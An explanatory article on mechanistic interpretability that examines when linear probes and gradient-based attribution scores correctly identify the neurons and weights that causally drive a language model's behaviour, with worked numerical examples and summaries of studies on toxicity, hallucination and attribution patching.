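# Agreement between probes and gradients as evidence that weights matter causally

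## What do probes and gradients pick out?

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers who want to know which weights matter for a behaviour, such as producing insults or answering "True" to a false statement, can rarely test each one, so they rank them with a score that takes less computation. Some scores come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity. Others come from gradients, which are derivatives that measure how fast the output changes as some part of the network changes. Each method produces a ranked list of candidates. When the same candidates appear near the top of both lists, the strength of the evidence that those weights help to cause the behaviour depends first on what the lists contain, which varies more than the word "weights"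 suggests.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream and written h. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to h. After the last layer, a final matrix turns h into a score for every token that might come next. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT2-medium, in which h has 1,024 entries and each of the 24 layers has 4,096 MLP neurons, for a total of 98,304.

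A neuron in this model has two sets of weights, the input weights k and the output vector v. The model passes the dot product k · h through a fixed non-linear function to get the neuron's activation a, so k determines when the neuron is active. The model then adds a·v to h, so v determines what the neuron contributes. The MLP output is the sum of a·v over all the neurons. The activation changes with every token, but v stays fixed.

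The input side is more complicated in newer models. Their "gated" neurons have two input vectors, and the activation is a product of two terms, one from each. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the field's common terms, calling both input vectors "readers" of the residual stream and the output vector the "writer". The output side keeps its simple form. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) write the MLP output of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as the same sum of activations times output vectors.

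### From a probe to a list of weights

To build a linear probe, researchers collect values of h from texts that have some property and texts that lack it. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The vector w is perpendicular to a flat boundary between the groups. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that when the groups separate perfectly and the fitting does not penalise large coefficients, the length of w grows without limit, so only its direction carries information.

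The entries of w are often called "weights" too, but they belong to the probe, and deleting the probe doesn't change what the model computes. The model's own weights are its parameters, such as the entries of k and v. People also use "weight" to mean the importance that a method assigns to a component. From here on, the probe has coefficients, the model has weights, and a method assigns scores. Drawing a conclusion about any of the model's weights from a large coefficient requires a rule that relates the two.

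If researchers train the probe on neuron activations, each coefficient corresponds to one neuron, so they can rank neurons by coefficient size. The ranking depends on scale, since a neuron whose activations are always small needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect on the classifier. The coefficient also does not distinguish among a neuron's individual weights, of which there are about two thousand in GPT2-medium.

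Researchers who study language models more often train the probe on h and then compare its weight vector w with each neuron's output vector v. Adding a·v to the residual stream changes the probe's score by a(w · v), so w · v is the neuron's direct contribution to the score per unit of activation. Most researchers rank neurons by the cosine similarity of w and v, which removes the advantage of long output vectors, even though a longer vector does move the residual stream further.

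Lee and colleagues used this method to look for the source of toxic text. They trained a probe on the Jigsaw dataset, which has 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over the tokens of each comment. It classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. They then compared the probe direction with the model's output vectors, which are columns of its weights and were not part of the probe's training data. They took the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe direction, about 0.13% of the total. To see which tokens these vectors promote, they multiplied them by the model's token embeddings and listed the tokens with the highest values. One vector in layer 19 promoted swear words, and another in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

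The number 128 was a choice, and other researchers have used different cut-offs. Hu and colleagues took the 20 best-aligned neurons in the last four layers and kept those whose promoted tokens matched the racial or ethnic group in question. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which looks for output vectors associated with political parties, keeps the positive and negative statistical outliers within each layer. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) counts every neuron with a cosine above 0.2. A "probe-identified" set therefore depends partly on the cut-off, and its size can differ between studies for reasons unrelated to the models.

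The same comparison works for input weights. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda studied a small transformer trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player to move, or held an opponent's piece. Nanda compared the input weights of layer-5 neurons with these probe directions. One neuron seemed to respond when a particular square was empty, the next square along the diagonal held an opponent's piece, and the square after that held the player's own piece. This pattern makes a move to the empty square legal. The probe directions accounted for 64% of that neuron's input. Nanda had picked the neuron by hand and called the analysis deliberately rough.

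The neurons whose input weights align with a probe direction may not be the ones whose output weights do. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the weight vectors of gated neurons across several models and finds that the gate and output vectors are typically close to perpendicular. A neuron can therefore write along the probe direction while its gate responds to a different direction. Researchers who claim that a probe identified certain weights need to specify whether they compared it with the neurons' input or output weights.

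### What the gradient scores estimate

A gradient is the derivative of a single number. During training that number is the loss, L, which measures the model's error. To study a particular behaviour, researchers often use a margin, M, the difference between the model's scores for two answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) subtract the score of "False" from the score of "True". One backward pass gives the derivative of L or M with respect to every weight and activation, so gradient-based scores take little compute. The main ones are as follows, where θ is a single weight of the model. L and M are interchangeable in each.

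| Score | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parameter gradient | absolute value of ∂L/∂θ | How fast the loss changes when θ moves by a tiny amount |
| Gradient times weight | θ · ∂L/∂θ | How much the loss would fall if someone set θ to zero |
| Gradient with respect to an activation | ∂M/∂a | How fast the margin changes when the activation a moves by a tiny amount |
| Activation times gradient | a · ∂M/∂a | How much the margin would fall if someone set a to zero |
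| Integrated gradients | (a − a₀) · average of ∂M/∂a on the straight path from a₀ to a | The component's share of the difference in margin between a baseline, a₀, and the actual activations |

An invented example shows how far a gradient-based estimate can be from the true effect of switching a neuron off. Suppose the margin M depends on one neuron's activation a as M = 10a − a², and that a is 4. The gradient there is 2, so activation times gradient predicts that switching the neuron off will lower the margin by 8. The true fall is 24. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 4, which gives 6, and multiplies it by 4 to give the correct 24. With many interacting neurons, the integrated scores still add up to the total change in the margin, but one neuron's score may not equal the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

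Only the top two rows of the table score parameters; the others score activations. In the experiments closest to the present question, Tiwari and colleagues score the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than neurons or weights of the language model. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The probe score for a feature with direction d is the absolute value of w · d, which has the same form as w · v but uses a dictionary direction in place of an output vector. The gradient score is the absolute derivative of the margin with respect to the feature's activation, averaged over statements.

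Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the clearest account of what such a score measures. They define the attribution of an edit Δ to the activations H as the average of Δ · ∇F over prompts, where F is the model output of interest and ∇F is its gradient. Zero-ablation removes the feature's current contribution, mean-ablation replaces it with a fixed reference amount, and steering adds the same vector on every prompt. One feature can therefore receive three different scores from the same gradient. Activation times gradient is the zero-ablation score with the sign reversed. These scores are all first-order estimates, so they can be inaccurate for a large edit, as in the example above.

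Gradient rankings also depend on how scores are averaged across prompts. If a feature raises the margin on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, the signed average, which Guo and colleagues use, is zero, but the average of the absolute values, which Tiwari and colleagues use, is large. Two gradient rankings can therefore disagree before either is compared with a probe.

The gradient must also be a gradient of the model's output, but researchers sometimes apply attribution methods to the probe instead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that integrated gradients and SHAP, a score based on game theory, give identical results on a linear probe. This happens because the derivative of w · h with respect to h is w everywhere. A linear probe therefore always agrees with its own gradient, and that agreement is not evidence about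 the model.

### Causal relevance

The claim "this neuron causes toxicity" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies an intervention, a behaviour and a set of inputs, such as "setting this neuron's activation to zero lowers the average toxicity score on these 1,199 prompts". Changing any of these may change the answer. For example, setting a neuron's activation to zero can affect toxicity even if replacing it with its average value does not, and a neuron can matter for insults in English but not in German.

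In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort causal claims in interpretability using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that association supports the claim that one can decode refusal from the layer, but an earlier computation might still drive both the activations and the refusal. Replacing the activations and counting refusals is an intervention, which shows the effect of the replacement on the prompts tested. Whether a different activation would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires further assumptions about what stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming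 more than the method had established.

A probe measures an association, but the literature disagrees about whether a gradient is correlational or causal. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* calls attribution scores correlational because computing them involves no intervention. That is right for attributions of a probe. For a derivative of the model's own output, Guo and colleagues give a better description: it is the exact rate at which the output responds to a vanishingly small edit on a given prompt. Such a derivative gives causal information, but the information is very local. Joshi and colleagues list the step from local sensitivity to a general causal role among the field's common inferential gaps.

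Actual interventions also differ in what they establish. A component gives control over a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. It is sufficient, in the ordinary sense, if activating it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" more weakly, for any intervention that shifts the average output. Steering demonstrates only control, because the added vector may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally take.

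The toxicity work includes both control along a direction and an edit to parameters. Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of the layer-19 output vector from the last layer's residual stream during generation, which lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 without changing the weight itself. They also fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and this lowered toxicity to 0.208. Multiplying the input weights of just seven probe-selected neurons by ten brought it back to 0.458, so this parameter edit was sufficient to undo the drop from training in that model, on those prompts.

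Quietening the neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe was far from enough to reproduce DPO's effect on toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the activations of the 256 best-aligned neurons in each of four models to their post-DPO values. This reproduced about 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

Necessity is hard to show because networks contain backup components. Nanda recalls an earlier study in which backup attention heads took over after researchers disabled the heads that normally did the job. Ablating a component can therefore leave a behaviour intact even though that component had been producing it.

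### The inference from agreement

A high probe score suggests that information about a property is present at a component, or that the component writes along the direction where the probe finds it. A high gradient score suggests that the output is sensitive to the component. When a component scores high on both, researchers take this as evidence that the model uses the information there. Tiwari and colleagues reason this way about SAE features, and treat a feature's presence on both lists as better evidence of behavioural relevance than its presence on the probe's list alone.

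Treating agreement between methods as evidence is reasonable in general. Nanda remarks that when many rough, at least somewhat uncorrelated techniques give the same explanation of a neuron, the explanation is probably right. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a probe direction with the difference between class averages, finds an average cosine similarity of 0.85, and treats the agreement as stronger evidence than either method's accuracy. But both methods use the same labelled activations, so their agreement supports a claim about how the classes separate, not about what the model does with that separation. A gradient of the model's output adds information that the labels do not contain.

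Still, a probe and a gradient can both rank a component highly for unrelated reasons. A neuron may write along a "toxicity" direction, which the probe detects, and also affect the next word through another part of its output vector, one related to grammar or topic. The inference requires the output to be sensitive to the component because of the information the probe detects, and neither ranking measures that directly.

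## When does a probe pick weights the model does not use?

Researchers train a probe on activations and labels, neither of which shows how later layers use the activations. A probe can therefore decode a quantity perfectly from units that have no effect on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network small enough to check by hand.

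### A perfect probe on units that do nothing

The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and returns their sum. It has three hidden units:

| Input weights | What the unit computes | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | i + j | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | i + j + k | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | k | 0 |

For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden activations are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe for i + j on the top unit makes no errors because the unit's activation equals i + j, and a probe for k on the bottom unit makes none because that activation equals k. Setting either unit to any other value does not change the output. This network therefore does not compute its output by adding i and j and then adding k, although a researcher who found i + j inside a trained network might reasonably conclude that the trained network works that way.

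Gradients would reveal most of this mistake. The derivative of the output with respect to the i + j unit's activation is zero, and so are the derivatives with respect to its three input weights. The exception is the unit's output weight. The output contains the term (output weight) × (i + j), so the derivative with respect to that weight is i + j, even though the weight is zero. Multiplying each derivative by its weight removes this exception. The derivatives follow from the weights above, though Geiger and colleagues do not calculate them.

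Trained networks rarely have output weights of exactly zero, so the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Large coefficients where there is no information

A probe can also put a large coefficient on a unit that, unlike the unused units in that network, contains no information about the property. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings, in which each "channel" is a sensor or a location in the brain. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the heartbeat channel from the mixed one recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has coefficients of 1 and −1, equal in size, although the heartbeat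 channel contains none of the signal.

The irrelevant channel can even get the larger coefficient. In another of their examples, two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 on channel A, and both average zero on channel B. Within each class, A has a variance of 1.02, B has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. B alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but the best classifier gives it twice the coefficient of A because B helps cancel the noise in A. The combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for A alone.

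Haufe and colleagues correct this by multiplying the vector of coefficients by the covariance matrix of the data. The result, called the activation pattern, describes how strongly each channel varies with the classifier's score. For channel B it is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, as it should be. For a classifier of this kind, the activation pattern points along the difference between the class averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and treats a probe's coefficients and the difference between the class averages as different objects.

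Choosing the probe direction or the activation pattern can reverse a ranking of neurons. Suppose the two channels were the only coordinates of a residual stream, and that one neuron wrote only to A and another only to B. The cosine similarity with the probe direction would be 0.45 for the first neuron and 0.89 for the second, so the neuron that writes to the uninformative coordinate would rank first. With the activation pattern, the cosines would be 1 and 0. This example concerns output vectors. The probe direction is easier to defend for input weights, because a later neuron that extracted the signal from noisy activations would need much the same noise-cancelling coefficients as the probe.

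In language models, the gap between a probe's direction and the activation pattern can be wide. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from runs where a model reasoned step by step and copied them, one at a time, into runs where it had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the copy produced the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained 150 probes to predict the label, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The activation pattern and the difference between the class averages pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe direction and the activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The corresponding cosine in *Beyond Fixed Directions*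 was 0.85, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the task and on how researchers fit the probe.

The probe direction was also less stable than the activation pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for the activation pattern. The test is lenient because any two versions share three quarters of their training questions.

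A stable activation pattern only describes how activations vary with a label. A direction common to many questions can be easy to measure but have little effect on the model's answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the models' answers with directions built separately for each question, which raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged those directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

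### How low-variance directions take over a probe

A coefficient can mislead because of noise cancellation, or because the probe was fitted without a penalty on large coefficients. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses linear regression probes, which predict a continuous quantity such as a year. It compares ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, with ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error. A larger λ means stronger regularisation.

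The analysis is easiest along the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. This lets one solve for each coefficient separately. Let z be an example's coordinate along one principal direction and f the quantity to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The coefficient c on that direction minimises

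sum of (c·z − f)² + λc²

over the n examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives c × (sum of z² + λ) = sum of z·f, and dividing by n gives

c = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n).

Without a penalty, the coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance. Even if a direction z has no relation to f, their covariance in a sample of size n is typically about σ_z·σ_f/√n rather than exactly zero, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Dividing by the variance, σ_z², gives a coefficient of about σ_f/(σ_z·√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks toward zero.

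To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a probe is fit to 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A direction with variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target (a correlation of 0.5) gets a coefficient of 0.25. An unrelated direction with variance 0.0001 typically gets a coefficient of about 1.1 from sampling noise, more than four times as large. With λ = 10,000, the useful direction's coefficient falls to 0.19 and the unrelated direction's falls to about 0.00009.

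A large coefficient on a coordinate with tiny values hardly changes the probe's predictions, so accuracy is of little use in detecting it. But the coefficient does change the probe's direction, and therefore the ranking of neurons.

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument in two models. The smaller is a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network must track the probability of each hidden state, and the correct probabilities are known exactly for every sequence. Emneby and colleagues trained probes on these probabilities, moved the activations along the probes' directions, and compared the model's predictions with the correct predictions for the new probabilities.

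In the other model, Llama-2-7B, they probed the residual stream at layer 8 for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To intervene, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts should move towards the other person's. The intervention loss is the squared error between the prediction after the swap and the other person's actual decade.

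The researchers also needed a direction known to affect the output. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one. It looks for the direction along which swapping activations between inputs best produces the expected change in output, regardless of how well a probe can decode the property from it.

| Model and method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
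|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both models, the unregularised probe had the lowest prediction error, but swaps along its direction had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe predicted less accurately, but swaps along its direction roughly halved the loss and did nearly as well as swaps along the DAS direction. On Llama, the cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.09 for the unregularised probe and 0.90 for the ridge probe.

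An unregularised probe spreads its coefficients over many directions, and a combination of them might matter even if no single one does. Emneby and colleagues checked this by running DAS within the span of the 100 principal directions with the largest coefficients in the Llama probe. They found no effective direction there, but those 100 directions account for only 34.8% of the sum of the squared coefficients.

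Testing the probe on new examples helps in some cases. The unregularised Llama probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, though, the unregularised probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, yet it had no effect. Sampling noise can't explain that result, because the main analysis included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the squared coefficients. Emneby and colleagues do not establish the source of its covariance. The variance is so small that rounding in the stored activations may be involved, which would make the small transformer an extreme case.

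The ridge results depend on how Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty λ. They fitted about a dozen ridge probes and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They trained each probe only to decode the property, so the closeness to DAS is informative, but the final probe is not independent of the intervention results. On the small transformer, choosing λ by prediction error would have selected the probe that has no effect when used to intervene.

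Too much regularisation can also make the probe direction worse. When λ is very large, the variance in the formula hardly matters and the coefficients become proportional to the covariances. They then point in the same direction as Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern for the unregularised probe, since multiplying covariance/variance by the variance gives the covariance. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as λ grew and then away from it, so the best direction lay between the ordinary coefficients and the activation pattern. A possible reason is that noise in a sample covariance grows with σ_z, so heavy regularisation lets in noise from high-variance directions. Llama's largest principal direction has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge direction.

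The language-model evidence covers one model and one property. The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, whereas most probes in language-model research are logistic classifiers for yes-or-no properties. Emneby and colleagues also tested directions, not neurons or individual weights. If their result carries over to rankings of output vectors, the neurons that align with an unregularised probe would tend to be those that hardly vary on the data or whose output other components cancel. This is because a neuron that wrote strongly and variably along a direction would normally give that direction some variance.

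### Choosing among correlated neurons

Researchers who train a probe directly on neuron activations often use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It sets most coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of neurons with nonzero coefficients. Ridge regression instead uses an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients and spreads the coefficients over neurons that contain the same information.

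The units that an L1 probe selects can be arbitrary, as Geiger and colleagues' network shows. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, so subtracting the third from the second also gives i + j. A probe for i + j with access to all three units makes no errors with coefficients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1) or any weighted average of the two. With a very weak penalty, the calculated coefficients are (1, 0, 0) for L1 and (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) for L2. The L1 probe therefore selects only the first unit, which the network doesn't use.

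Real neurons are rarely exact combinations of one another, but many are strongly correlated, and a probe's choice between them can depend on small accidents of the training data. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this problem affected an earlier claim that a small set of MLP neurons detects and helps cause hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). They used Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). They had each model answer every question ten times, kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, and trained an L1 classifier on those measurements. The classifier kept between 4 and 10 of Gemma's 348,160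 MLP neurons.

The selected neurons predicted hallucination. On BioASQ the classifier had an AUROC of 0.974, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one. The choice of neurons was much less reliable. For each dataset, Cavus and colleagues counted the selected neurons that had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. They refitted the classifier on five random resamples of the data and measured the overlap between the resulting lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons two lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them. They also refitted it with an L2 penalty, took as many top-ranked neurons as the L1 penalty had selected, and counted how many were in both sets.

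| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a strongly correlated alternative | Average Jaccard index between resamples | L1 neurons also at the top with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two lists of ten neurons with a Jaccard index of 0.47 share about six neurons. Changing the type of penalty altered the list far more than resampling the data did, and at most a quarter of the original neurons remained.

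Different lists of neurons can also predict about equally well. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, and one trained on NQ-Open itself scored 0.702, though their selections had only one neuron in common. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, far more than two random draws from 348,160 would, so the choice is not completely arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds part of a larger group of correlated neurons that carries information about hallucination, and that the neurons on the list are not unique in carrying it.

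It is harder to tell from Cavus and colleagues' results whether the selected neurons matter causally. Setting the nine TriviaQA neurons from their main run to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, more than half of that drop. The paper presents the selected neurons' effect beyond that of random neurons as statistically significant, but the test it reports compares the selected neurons with no intervention, not with the random ones. One would also expect accuracy to rise, not fall, after removing neurons that cause wrong answers. However, the selection includes neurons with coefficients of either sign. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for general damage to the model's abilities.

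They also left for future work an experiment that suppresses the correlated neurons the classifier passed over, which would be the most important comparison here. Two neurons can have almost identical activations but very different output vectors, so one might affect the answer while the other doesn't. A probe trained on activations has no information about output vectors, so it can't tell these neurons apart.

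The same instability appears in SAE features. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at several strengths of regularisation, and accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each regularised probe with the 30 from the unregularised one. As the regularisation grew, the Jaccard index fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07, or 23, 18 and 4 shared features. This dependence on regularisation also limits how closely a probe's top features can agree with a gradient ranking.

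Tiwari and colleagues avoided the problem by using a direction that doesn't require choosing a penalty. They fitted the activations as a function of the truth labels, the reverse of what a classifier does, so their direction is closer to an activation pattern than to a set of classifier coefficients. This makes the list of features reproducible. But among the features best aligned with that direction, those not also ranked highly by gradient had much less effect on the model's answers.

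## When does a gradient rank weights wrongly?

Adding a gradient ranking to a probe's ranking helps only if the gradient shows which components the output depends on. Researchers usually want to know the effect of removing a component entirely, but a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removal.

### From a derivative to the effect of removal

Let M(θ) be the margin as a function of a single weight θ, with the rest of the model fixed. Taylor's theorem gives the margin at zero from the derivatives at the weight's current value:

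M(0) = M(θ) − θ·M′(θ) + ½θ²·M″(θ) − …

The fall in the margin when someone removes the weight is therefore

M(θ) − M(0) = θ·M′(θ) − ½θ²·M″(θ) + …

The first-order estimate keeps only θ·M′(θ), the gradient-times-weight score. The same formula works for activations. In the earlier example with M = 10a − a², the second-order term is the 16 missing from the first-order estimate.

On a single token, the first-order estimates for all the weights in a neuron's output vector v add up to the neuron's activation-times-gradient score, because setting either v or the activation a to zero removes a·v from the residual stream.

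The first-order estimate of the effect of removing a weight is the weight times its gradient, so ranking weights by gradient size alone can be wrong. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 has an estimate of 0.05, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 has an estimate of 1. Gradient size ranks the first weight higher, although removing the second probably matters far more.

If the gradient is taken of the loss instead of the margin, and training has reached a minimum of the loss, the average gradient on the training data is zero for every weight. The first-order estimates of the effect of removal are then all zero, and the whole effect comes from the higher-order terms.

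### Saturation

The first-order estimate is far too small when a weight's effect has levelled off. Suppose the margin is M = 10(1 − e^(−θ)), where θ is the weight. M rises steeply at first and then flattens towards 10. At θ = 6 the gradient is only 0.025, so the estimate is 0.15, but removing the weight lowers the margin by 9.98. If a second weight made a separate contribution of the same form and had a value of 1, its estimate would be 3.7 and its true effect 6.3, so the gradient would wrongly rank it above the first.

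Including the second-order term raises the estimate for the first weight from 0.15 to only 0.59, because the curve bends very little where it is flat. The term can still help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. For the first weight, the ratio is 3. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

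Saturation is common in attention, where the softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α), or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The derivative at the starting point reflects almost none of this later increase. *AtP* (2024) finds that many of the components that gradients wrongly rank low are keys and queries, the vectors used to compute attention scores, and attributes these errors to saturation.

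Saturation also affects the gradient score that Tiwari and colleagues use for SAE features. A saturated feature would be missing from the gradient list, and so from the shared set, even if the probe ranked it first and the behaviour depended on it.

Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a path that includes the steep part of the curve. In the example, the average gradient is 1.66, and multiplying by 6 gives the correct 9.98. Researchers approximate the average with a limited number of points. With evenly spaced points that include the current value but not zero, the estimate is 5.2 for 5 points, 7.3 for 10 and 9.0 for 30.

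### Redundancy

Even an exact integral can't give one number that measures the effect of every removal. Suppose the same margin depends on two weights through their sum, as M = 10(1 − e^(−(θ₁ + θ₂))), and that both weights are 3. Setting either weight alone to zero lowers the margin only from about 9.98 to 9.50, because the other weight is still there.

| | One weight | Both weights |
|---|---|---|
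| First-order estimate | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.99 | 9.98 |
| True effect of removal | 0.47 | 9.98 |

These integrated gradients follow a path that shrinks both weights together. They split the joint effect equally between the weights, so the sum of the two scores is correct for removing the pair, but each score is about ten times too high for removing one weight alone. If the path shrank one weight and held the other at 3, the score would be 0.47, which is correct for removing one weight but far too low for the pair. Both paths are valid, so a researcher has to choose between them.

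A ranking that scores components one at a time leaves out the interaction between weights. In the second-order expansion for removing two weights, this interaction is a term with the product θ₁θ₂. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure such terms for n components grows with n².

Redundancy can also make a gradient too high. Suppose that one neuron adds 5 to the margin, and a second, inactive neuron adds 5 instead if the first one's contribution falls below 2.5. A tiny reduction in the first neuron lowers the margin proportionally, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing it is 5. But removing it leaves the margin unchanged, because the second neuron replaces its contribution.

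### Errors in language models

Researchers usually test first-order estimates against activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on tasks that included indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must predict which of two names comes next. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects.

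| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Integrated gradients removed most of the error on IOI but little of it on factual recall. This is surprising because integrating along one component's own path with enough points should recover its effect exactly. Zhang and Wang's correction, which adds second-order terms at five points along the path, left almost the same error on Gemma (40.7%), so having too few points is unlikely to explain it.

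A ranking can get most of its top entries right even when some scores are far off. On GPT-2 IOI, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 attention heads that activation patching ranked highest. But it underestimated the effect of one head, which responds to repeated names, by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

A component's own non-linearity poorly predicts these errors. Zhang and Wang found that the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded to the change.

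Later layers can also cancel a component's effect. *AtP* compares a component's direct effect on the output with its total effect, which also includes its effects through later layers. For two of the worst-ranked neurons, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so the indirect effects must have cancelled most of them. At a ratio of 12.2, a 5% error in the estimated direct effect equals 61% of the total.

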